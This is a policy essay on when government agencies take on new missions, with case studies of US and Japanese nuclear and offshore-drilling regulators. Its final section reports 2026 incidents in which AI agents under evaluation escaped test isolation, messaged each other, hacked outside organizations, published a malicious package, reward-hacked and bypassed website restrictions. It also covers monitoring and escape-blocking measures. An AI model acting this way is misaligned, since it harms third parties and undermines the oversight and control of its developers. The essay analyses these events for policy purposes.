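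Abolition is also an imperfect measure. The data list the Federal Power Commission as abolished in 1977, although FERC continued its dam licensing. The sample also leaves out bureaus inside cabinet departments, such as the FBI and the Forest Service. The study is therefore a weak reason for an agency to avoid early change. But it counts against the common assumption that agencies that fail to adapt soon disappear, since Boin and colleagues found that leaving the mission alone had no significant effect on whether an agency was abolished.

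### Agencies built to last

An agency's original design may affect its survival more than what it does later. This is the main argument of the political scientist David Lewis, whose research Boin and colleagues summarize. Politicians can insulate a new agency from interference, for example by putting a board in charge instead of a single administrator, and Lewis found that insulated agencies last longer.

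The study of 142 agencies partly supports this view. Boin and colleagues ranked agencies by legal origin, from an act of Congress, through a reorganization plan and an executive order, to a departmental order. Each step down raised the hazard of termination by a little over half. The hazard ratio was 2.67 for agencies with a built-in end date and 3.15 for those in the smallest quarter by budget. Having a board seemed to lower the hazard, but the effect wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the timing of mission changes over two years.

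This matters because presidents can create agencies without Congress. Howell and Lewis note that they often do so when they can't persuade Congress to build the agency they want. Such an agency can start work sooner, but on these figures it is less likely to survive than one created by statute. Agencies can also lose their independence while their work continues. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States*, gives the example of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose functions moved into the State Department in 1999.

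When Congress shields an agency from political pressure, it protects the agency's new mission, but it also makes the agency harder to redirect if its work later becomes outdated.

### What a command in law secures

The best evidence for the legal view is that FERC's decisions changed and that people could still enforce the new duty decades later, under presidents with very different priorities. The 1986 act stated a goal and also gave agencies with their own biologists a formal role in each license. By contrast, the laws that merely allowed the Soil Conservation Service to do broader environmental work had achieved little by the end of 1974.

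A law can't guarantee that an agency will put a new task first. *Political Control, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Agency Structure*, a dissertation based partly on federal executives' perceptions of their own agencies, found that agencies with multiple missions put the president's policy demands ahead of Congress's. Adding a second mission by statute could therefore give the president more influence over which mission the agency pursues.

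Congress also often fails to act, and agencies sometimes go ahead without a new law. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence 2014) discusses how the EPA applied the Clean Air Act to climate change. This is an exception to the claim that change requires a new law, though the EPA still needed a statute broad enough to cover the problem. Freeman (2017) found that energy and environmental regulators tend to justify new policies as necessary for their traditional mandates, and that their governing statutes still limit them. An agency that takes on a problem this way is therefore likely to absorb it into its existing mission.

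## Whether to build a new agency or reform an old one

If an old agency is likely to fit a new problem into its existing mission, the government could give the problem to a new agency instead. A new agency has no existing duties, such as building dams or paying pensions, and it can hire people for the new work from the start. Supporters of reform answer that a new agency takes years to become useful and often ends up employing the same people as the old one.

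### The case for a new agency

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman made the most general argument for starting afresh, in articles from 1977 and 1984. They argued that people rely on an organization to do the same thing well every time and to account for how it did it, which requires keeping much the same structure from day to day. Organizations that keep rearranging themselves become unreliable and tend to fail, so most of the survivors are hard to change. Hannan and Freeman therefore attributed inertia to selection rather than bad management.

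Hannan and Freeman thought an organization can change many things, such as how many offices it has, but rarely changes its core, which includes its goals, its lines of authority and its basic way of working. A change to the core sets off other changes. An agency with a new goal needs new kinds of staff, who need new procedures, which upset the old chain of command, and the old work suffers in the meantime. New kinds of organization therefore come mostly from founding new organizations rather than changing old ones.

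This argument fits restaurants better than government agencies, because it depends on many organizations competing and failing. Governments rarely abolish agencies, so selection probably explains less of agencies' inertia, though training, budgets and allies can cause inertia without selection. One reason to favor reform is that Hannan and Freeman expected new organizations to fail more often than old ones, because new ones start without routines or a reputation.

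A second argument builds on Biber's theory of why agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure. One remedy he considers is to split the agency. Agencies often have conflicting goals. For example, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to encourage both the growth and the safety of civil aviation, and it told the Food and Drug Administration to keep unsafe drugs off the market but also to review new ones promptly.

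An invented example shows how the neglect happens. An agency has 100 engineers, who either license new chemical plants or look for dangers in existing ones. It must put at least 50 on licensing and at least 20 on safety. A licensing engineer completes four licenses a year, each worth one point to the public. A safety engineer prevents six points' worth of harm a year but raises questions that hold up one license, so the net value is five points.

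The legislature can count licenses but notices only a third of the harm prevented, because fires that never start leave no record. It therefore credits the agency with two points for each safety engineer and subtracts one for the delayed license.

| | 80 on licensing, 20 on safety | 50 on licensing, 50 on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from the legislature | 80 × 4 + 20 × 1 = 340 | 50 × 4 + 50 × 1 = 250 |
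| Value to the public | 80 × 4 + 20 × 5 = 420 | 50 × 4 + 50 × 5 = 450 |

By keeping safety to the legal minimum, the agency earns 90 more points of credit and does 30 points less good.

Now suppose the legislature moves 50 of the engineers to a separate safety agency. Their new managers lose no credit when a license is late, and they can't send anyone back to licensing. But the safety engineers used to learn about a plant's weak points from the colleagues who had licensed it, and now they must ask another agency for its files. If each of them prevents 5.4 points of harm instead of 6, the total value is 200 + 50 × (5.4 − 1) = 420, the same as before the split. In this example, the split is worthwhile only if it reduces the safety engineers' effectiveness by less than a tenth. The legislature still can't see most of what they achieve, so it may cut their budget when money is short.

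*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programs perform worse. The main reason seems to be that some programs require an agency to support and restrain the same people. Staff in such agencies are also less certain how their work connects to the agency's goals. But separating the conflicting missions can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination, according to the study.

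### The case for reform

An existing agency has legal powers, offices, trained staff and allies. FERC, for example, already issued the licenses that dam owners needed, so Congress could protect fish by changing the terms on which FERC issued them. A new river agency would have had to take the licensing power from FERC or do without it. Witt didn't have to recruit a new workforce at FEMA, and within months of his appointment the agency was sending supplies ahead of a hurricane.

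When experts are scarce, a new agency may also have to hire them from the old agency or from the companies it regulates. Proposals to create an AI agency face this difficulty. Moving an existing agency can cut it off from its sources of support, as happened to FEMA after it joined the Department of Homeland Security.

Biber doubts that splitting agencies is often practical, because their goals tend to be closely linked. No US agency has only one goal, since Congress requires all of them to consider the environment, release information and limit paperwork. A new agency might start with a clear purpose and then pick up other duties.

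An old agency's staff and allies let it start quickly on a new problem, but they may also keep it doing its old work. Reform should therefore work best when the new problem resembles something the agency already does, as natural disasters did at FEMA. The case for a new agency is stronger if the problem calls for different skills and solving it would hurt the old agency's supporters. But a new agency has to differ from the old one in more than name, so the important question in each of the following cases is what happened to the staff, powers, money and rules.

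### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, along with the existing staff and regulations for that work. Research and promotion went to another new agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. If the conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it had been the main problem, the split should have improved safety.

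On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while the operators, misled by an indicator light, believed the valve was closed. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident and the regulator.

In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One NRC commissioner thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed. As early as 1975, it considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but industry opposition delayed them.

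Many of the NRC's other failures had little to do with promoting nuclear power. Its engineers concentrated on equipment and paid little attention to the people who operated it. They reviewed parts labeled "safety-related" most closely. The relief valve didn't get the label because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve didn't get it because the relief valve was in front. The NRC also required companies to analyze only accidents that began with a single failure, but several things went wrong at Three Mile Island.

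Warnings moved slowly through the agency too. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned off the emergency cooling too early, the same mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island. An NRC inspector raised the issue in 1978 but made no progress for about five months. He finally met with two of the commissioners a week before the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) compared eight investigations and found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

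The NRC had a new name, its own budget and more independence, but most of its staff and rules came from the Atomic Energy Commission. Some of the habits that mattered most in 1979, such as the focus on equipment, were professional habits that a split would not have changed. Four years of separation had clearly not been enough to fix safety regulation, but this is only a partial test of the case for a new agency. Kemeny's commission spent six months on one accident at one plant, and nobody had examined the Atomic Energy Commission in the same way, so safety might have been worse without the split.

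The commission wanted to completely restructure the NRC under a single administrator from outside the agency, who could bring in "new blood". It worried that the same organizations would make the improvements in a "business as usual" atmosphere. Carter instead kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more power. The NRC then required better operator training and control rooms, and it stationed more inspectors at plants. The accident probably changed the regulator more than the 1974 split had, though the NRC was reformed rather than replaced.

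### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, ordered the breakup of MMS. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that he argued the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" that "must be divided". Leasing, safety and revenue each went to a separate body.

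Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that conflicting missions explain what went wrong. He argues mainly that collecting revenue and managing drilling were already separate in practice. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) kept its revenue staff, mostly tax and business professionals, in Colorado, and its engineers and inspectors near the Gulf. MMS had become notorious in 2008 because some employees had accepted gifts from oil companies or had sexual relationships with industry contacts, but those employees worked on the revenue side and didn't inspect rigs.

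Before the spill, MMS's critics mostly wanted the government to combine more functions. The Interior Department had created MMS in 1982 because the two older agencies that shared the work had what a House committee called "problems of neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Auditors later found repeatedly that MMS failed to collect all the money it should, partly because its revenue staff couldn't easily get data from the people who managed the drilling. Carrigan lists several bills from the years before the spill that would have reorganized MMS, but none would have broken it up.

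He also argues that the pressure to drill came from outside MMS. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 congressional hearings with MMS witnesses dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 to 2009 only one did, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Congress passed laws to encourage deepwater drilling, presidents of both parties supported more of it, and by early 2010 polls showed that more Americans prioritized energy production over the environment than the reverse. A separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress and voters.

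This argument is persuasive about revenue but weaker about leasing. Carrigan describes leasing and safety as parts of one tightly connected program, so the people who wanted leases to succeed worked closely with the people who checked the drilling. A bipartisan federal commission found in 2011 that this combination caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and left the agency more open to outside pressure (quoted in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, a 2026 news story from the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman). Carrigan's evidence doesn't rule out these problems.

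The breakup changed little about how people worked. The leasing and safety bureaus kept their headquarters in the same New Orleans office and used the same computer system. A task force identified at least 49 ways the bureaus depended on each other and arranged for all of them to continue. One official told GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem.

The new rules and money probably mattered more. In October 2010 the department tightened the requirements for well design and for blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. It also required every operator to have a plan to manage safety hazards. MMS had worked on such plans with the industry since the early 1990s but had never made them compulsory. The department published both rules a year before it separated leasing from safety, so it didn't need the split to write them. The Obama administration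 also asked Congress for $91 million more for the following year, $25 million of it from inspection fees.

The new safety bureau was slow to develop its own way of working. Almost six years after the Deepwater Horizon spill, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau still investigated accidents under policies from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 the bureau had its regional environmental staff report directly to headquarters, so that regional managers interested in production couldn't overrule them. It reversed this in 2015 without giving a clear reason. In February 2017 GAO put the restructuring of offshore oversight on its list of high-risk government programs.

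These audits measure procedures, and a bureau with an outdated manual might still inspect rigs well. The bureau also improved, issuing new policies and handbooks in 2017 and 2018, and GAO eventually marked its main recommendations as carried out. A GAO official who criticized the bureau's reliance on consultants also credited it with much progress since the spill, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. The department had introduced special salary rates for its oil and gas staff but hadn't checked whether they worked, according to the journal's *GAO report calls on DOI to evaluate post-Macondo staff upgrade steps*.

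Leasing and safety stayed separate for less than 15 years. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the two bureaus back together as the Marine Minerals Administration and left the revenue office separate. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger by attributing the disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to how MMS was organized, and by arguing that two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems. All the safety regulations stay in force.

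In *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, Stevenson (2026) reports that former investigators warned the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight. One of them, who had led the bipartisan inquiry, called the plan "exceedingly reckless", while Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still make safety a priority. Salazar had split MMS by a secretary's order, so a later secretary needed only another order to reverse the split, but the 2010 rules outlasted the agency that Salazar created to enforce them.

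### Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima

When an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials normally moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry during their careers, so a safety official who made trouble for a power company might later work for someone who wanted its reactors running. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" and blamed it partly on the closeness between regulators and industry.

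In September 2012 the Japanese government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent body under five commissioners. Its secretariat opened with more than 450 staff, most of them from the old agency. This resembled the American mistake of 1974, but the law that created the authority included a "no-return rule", which barred its staff from moving back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. The rule allowed exceptions during the first five years.

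The rule left the same people in place but changed their career prospects. An engineer who expects to spend the rest of a career at the regulator has less reason to please the economy ministry. But the rule couldn't change what engineers already believed about reactor safety, and its exceptions allowed some staff to return to the ministry while the authority was still establishing its practices. In 2014 the authority also absorbed a technical support organization, which brought it to about 1,000 staff and gave it more in-house expertise.

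The authority's powers and rules changed more than the NRC's had in 1974. New standards took effect in 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. By the end of 2024, operators had restarted only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident. The regulator's strictness explains only part of this, because courts and local governments blocked some restarts and companies retired many reactors. The authority's first formal rejection of a restart, in November 2024, is better evidence of its strictness. It rejected the restart of a reactor at the Tsuruga plant because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

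The authority's independence has limits. In 2023 parliament moved the rule on how long reactors may operate from the nuclear safety law to a law that the economy ministry administers. The authority still checks whether aging reactors are safe, but the ministry now decides how long they may run.

The table compares what changed in the three cases.

| | US nuclear regulator, 1975 | US drilling bureaus, 2010–2011 | Japanese nuclear regulator, 2012 |
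|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly from the old agency | Mostly from the old agency, in the same offices | Mostly from the old agency, with limits on going back |
| Powers | Mostly inherited | Mostly inherited | More independence and power over existing reactors |
| Money | Separate budget | Separate budgets and a large requested increase | Separate budget, and about 1,000 staff after the 2014 merger |
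| Rules | Mostly inherited | New drilling and workplace safety rules | New standards for all reactors |

Japan's replacement looks the most like a redefinition, mainly because of the decisions the new agency made. But Japan had also just suffered the worst accident of the three, and a reformed safety agency with the same new standards might have become equally strict. None of the cases fully tests Hannan and Freeman's argument, which was about new organizations with their own ways of working. All three governments started with staff who had learned how to work at the old agency.

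### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from governments that faced the same problem at about the same time, where some built a new agency and others reformed an old one. For example, the Fukushima accident showed every country with reactors the danger of floods and earthquakes, and Japan replaced its regulator while the United States kept the NRC. Researchers could compare how soon each regulator imposed new standards on existing reactors and how often it made companies pay for expensive changes. But the accident happened in Japan, so it would be fairer to compare the United States with other countries that saw it from abroad. Researchers could also compare offshore drilling regulators, because Norway and the United Kingdom separated leasing from safety regulation long before the United States did.

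Such studies would need a better measure than major accidents, which are too rare. According to Carrigan, drilling in US federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil in the 35 years to 2009, and Deepwater Horizon then spilled about 40 times as much in three months. Judged by oil spilled, MMS would have seemed to be doing well until the day of the explosion. Small leaks, near misses and faults found by inspectors are more common, but companies may report more of them to a regulator they fear, which would make an effective regulator look worse.

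Researchers should also record where each agency's staff came from. If new agencies do better only when they hire mostly from outside, hiring is probably the cause, and an old agency might get the same benefit by recruiting the same people. If new agencies do better even when staffed from the old ones, independence or career rules such as Japan's are more likely the cause.

The merger of the American drilling bureaus could have been a useful test of whether separating them had made a difference, since the regulations stay the same and most of the staff could too. If inspectors found as many faults and imposed as many penalties after the merger as before, the separation probably hadn't mattered much. But the administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman. If inspections get worse, it will be hard to tell whether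 the merger or the cuts were responsible.

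## Whether AI misalignment could create these conditions

In the second half of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers or used websites in ways nobody had asked for. These incidents are the closest misalignment has come to causing a disaster. They also gave Congress and the White House a reason to act, and created more work for AI alignment specialists, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend.

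### The 2026 agent incidents

The first and most serious case came from a test at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well several models could attack software by asking them to break into programs and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models ran on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found flaws in a shared software service and used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then looked for the answers to the test, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it seemed likely to have the answers.

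The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198. Most agents already had the correct text but kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp what that meant.

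Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three cases in which its Claude models had attacked real organizations. In one, the model attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository where programmers get Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the attacks. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which it had found in transcripts that the first search missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

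On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published concerns about its own tests of Mythos 5. The model had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* lists two more companies. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, a security startup that had also worked on the Anthropic tests. In September Google confirmed, after The Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular.

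The next victim was the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports him saying that investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information, and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. He also raised the case in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected.

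On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. For example, some had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. The research lab Transluce separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. Within hours OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

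The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, were milder. For instance, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access token. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case that was easy for anyone to understand, in which a Claude model submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

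| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who disclosed it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July | July 16; cause on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Stolen credentials and limited private data |
| Claude, three organizations | April or later | July 30 | Anthropic | Stolen credentials, database access |
| Claude, fourth case | January | September 9 | Anthropic | Break-in at outside organizations |
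| Claude in UK government tests | By early August | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Effects on real people and organizations |
| Meta model | By early August | August 5 | Meta | One company hacked |
| Gemini | May | September 18 | Google, after a press inquiry | Three companies hacked |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | September 24 | Australian prime minister | Non-public files opened |
| False murder tip | July 18 | October 9–10 | Anthropic and the police | One false tip, marked as spam |

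### Whether the incidents work as focusing events

The break-in at Hugging Face comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was sudden and became public within days. The public learned of most of the other incidents from announcements made months after they happened. The Medicare case took 14 weeks to come out, and the false murder tip took about 12. Every incident in the table with a known date had happened by the end of July, so someone following the news in September could easily have thought that AI agents were getting worse, when the main change was that companies were disclosing more.

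The harm was real but hard to see. The companies and victims reported no injuries, and no major service went down for the public. In this respect the incidents resemble the Three Mile Island accident more than the Exxon Valdez spill.

Few of the victims were likely to arouse much sympathy either. Some are technology companies. Anthropic has not named the organizations in its reports, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police spoke of "real victims, grieving families" when they criticized the false tip, but the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

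A greater obstacle is that companies control most of the evidence. An oil spill washes up on a beach whether or not the shipping company admits to it, but some victims of these agents learned of the attack only because Anthropic told them. The Philadelphia police learned of their case the same way. Companies can therefore choose when to disclose an incident, how to describe it and whom to tell first. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved by the time it published its October report. Such steps are responsible, but they also make a public shock less likely. The exceptions to this control were Hugging Face's own detection, the Journal's inquiry to Google, the UK institute's report, Albanese's announcement and Transluce's research, which suggest that outsiders can reveal some cases, though probably not most.

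The incidents had some effect. OpenAI twice stopped training models, which set back its research considerably, and legislators revived several bills. But an agency official who prefers the old mission can fairly say that nothing has happened yet on the scale of the disasters that changed the FBI and FEMA.

### The dispute over cause

Some people see the incidents as AI systems getting around limits set by humans to pursue their own goals. Others blame companies for testing dangerous software carelessly. Ortutay reports that industry critics attribute many of the incidents to security lapses, so the second explanation is not just an excuse from companies.

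There is a strong case that the companies were careless. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Claude believed what it was told, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The companies had also switched off the safeguards that protect their public products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to break into computer systems in this test by a factor of more than 100. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.

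In July, Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It changed its mind in September, after its staff reread the record of Mythos 5's attack and reran the model from various points in it, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment. They had interpreted evidence in ways that excused what they were doing, and they had recklessly kept trying to finish their tasks. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

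Two other cases are hard to explain by a configuration mistake. At OpenAI, the agents had no existing way out and had to find one through flaws that nobody knew about. In the UK government tests, the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 still went beyond what the testers had sanctioned. Even if it was careless to give such a model internet access, that would not explain what the model did with it. The institute no longer gives such access as standard practice.

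The claim that the systems had "ends of their own" goes further than the evidence. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. OpenAI found behavior a little closer to that claim, since some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. Other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Most of the agents were only trying to pass a test, but the break-ins still count as misalignment because neither developers nor users intended them.

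Both explanations can be right, since either better security or a better-behaved model might have prevented an incident. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been properly isolated. But the model matters too. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This difference may not carry over to real systems, partly because the newer models took these actions only after stating that they were in a simulation.

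The choice of explanation matters for government because each points to a different agency. If the cause is poor security, the problem belongs to a cybersecurity agency, which can help victims, warn about weaknesses and set standards for isolating tests. Australia began with its cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, which is helping with a forensic investigation of the Medicare case, including which other systems the agent affected. A prosecutor could also take up the incidents as computer crimes. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the incidents were foreseeable and possibly illegal. He wants a temporary recall of general-purpose agents, which sounds more like the work of a product safety regulator.

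If the cause is misalignment, someone has to examine how the company trained the model, test whether the behavior will recur, and perhaps delay the model's release. Cybersecurity agencies and prosecutors don't normally do this. The work would suit an AI testing body like the UK institute or its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, if it had enough staff and could get access to the companies.

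Existing agencies will find the security explanation easier to accept, because it lets them use the staff and powers they already have. It is also partly true, so it will be hard to criticize them for treating misalignment as part of their existing work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. That should prevent many repeats, but it would do less about an agent that a customer has deliberately connected to the internet. Some of Anthropic's October cases happened outside hacking tests, when Claude could not finish an ordinary task and went around a restriction. An agency that had required only better-isolated tests would have missed those cases.

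### Whether to wait for better evidence

An agency may also hesitate because the research on loss of control is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people strategically, preserving itself and copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

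They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, and no property was rated higher. The evidence on copying was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, pointed slightly against it. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The sample probably favored striking results, because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence, but it still didn't support a stronger conclusion.

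An official could reasonably take the weak evidence as a reason to spend scarce money on better-established dangers. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, but they also reject the idea that weak evidence justifies doing nothing. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of a catastrophe, and the studies covered only systems released up to mid-2025. For the most dangerous abilities, it may be impossible to get realistic proof responsibly. Nobody should release a system onto the internet to see whether people can get it back, because in the worst case it might be too late to correct anything.

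This reply is persuasive about the most severe cases, but it doesn't help an agency decide how much to spend, and one could use it to defend preparing for almost any imagined catastrophe. It is more practical to look for the smaller failures that ought to come first if the danger is real. The 2026 incidents are failures of this kind. OpenAI found that one of the main causes of the Hugging Face incident was reward hacking, in which a system gets credit for a task in a way its developers didn't intend. Reward hacking is one of the eight properties, and the incident shows that it can cause harm outside a laboratory. The incident is much weaker evidence that an AI system would try to preserve itself or resist correction.

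### Where the alignment specialists are

Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows why an agency might want people from a new profession. A security investigator could have found the configuration mistake and closed the case. Finding that the mistake was only part of the explanation required people who knew how to rerun a model with altered evidence and study its internal activity.

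Few people specialize in alignment. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, and alignment is only part of that field. The number has probably grown since. An agency would not need nearly as many alignment specialists as the roughly 1,900 analysts the FBI added in the decade after September 11, but even a hundred would be a large share of the field.

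Many of the people an agency would need to hire work for the companies it would have to examine. Others work at the UK institute or at small research organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident together. The incidents have also increased the companies' demand for these people. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment after July, and both it and Anthropic expanded their alignment training. A disaster can therefore make these people harder to hire just when an agency gets the money to hire them.

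Pay makes this worse, because the ordinary federal pay scale in the United States stops a little below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies have advertised research jobs at well over $300,000 plus shares. Special pay rates can narrow the gap but not close it. Some people will accept less money for public work, as many at the UK institute have, but relying only on them to staff an agency would be risky.

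Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. US law generally bars federal employees from official work that would affect their own finances, so a researcher who owned shares in an AI company would usually have to sell them or stay out of its cases. Future jobs can also create conflicts. The biologists who joined the Army Corps of Engineers could hope to work for a state wildlife department later, which gave them a reason to defend fish. An alignment specialist's next employer, by contrast, may well be a company whose model the agency has just criticized. Japan dealt with a similar problem by restricting where its nuclear safety staff could work next, but alignment is such a small field that a rule like that would probably put off many applicants.

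Regulators hired from AI companies won't necessarily protect those companies. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence. People who risk their careers this way might make good regulators.

Specialists also need access to the companies' models and records. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it read transcripts from well beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. But Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, for an initial eight weeks. An agency without the legal power to require access would have to ask each company for similar terms, and it could lose its access if it published something that embarrassed the company.

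### The White House and agency leaders

James Lee Witt had President Clinton's support at FEMA, but an agency head who wanted to take on misalignment in 2026 would have had little help from President Donald Trump. In September Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". He agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but said afterward that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Marcus complained at the time that the administration had opened no investigation and made no statement.

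Carpenter's research suggests a slower route. A bureau chief could start with a modest service, such as helping victims find out what an agent did in their systems, and build a reputation from there. The potential supporters are as mixed as Pinchot's were, including senators from both parties, companies like Hugging Face, police departments and, unusually, the AI industry. Condon reports that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown in AI development. Their support might fade if an agency began to delay their own products, and Trump has been suspicious of their calls for regulation.

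Relying on agency heads to change their agencies' missions may take too long. Harvey Wiley needed twenty years to get his food and drug law, and AI systems change a great deal in a single year. A president can also dismiss an agency head who moves too fast. This approach is therefore more promising in countries whose national leaders already take the problem seriously. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese personally called OpenAI's chief executive to complain about the Medicare case, though so far Australia has mostly treated it as a break-in.

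### Congress and the midterm elections

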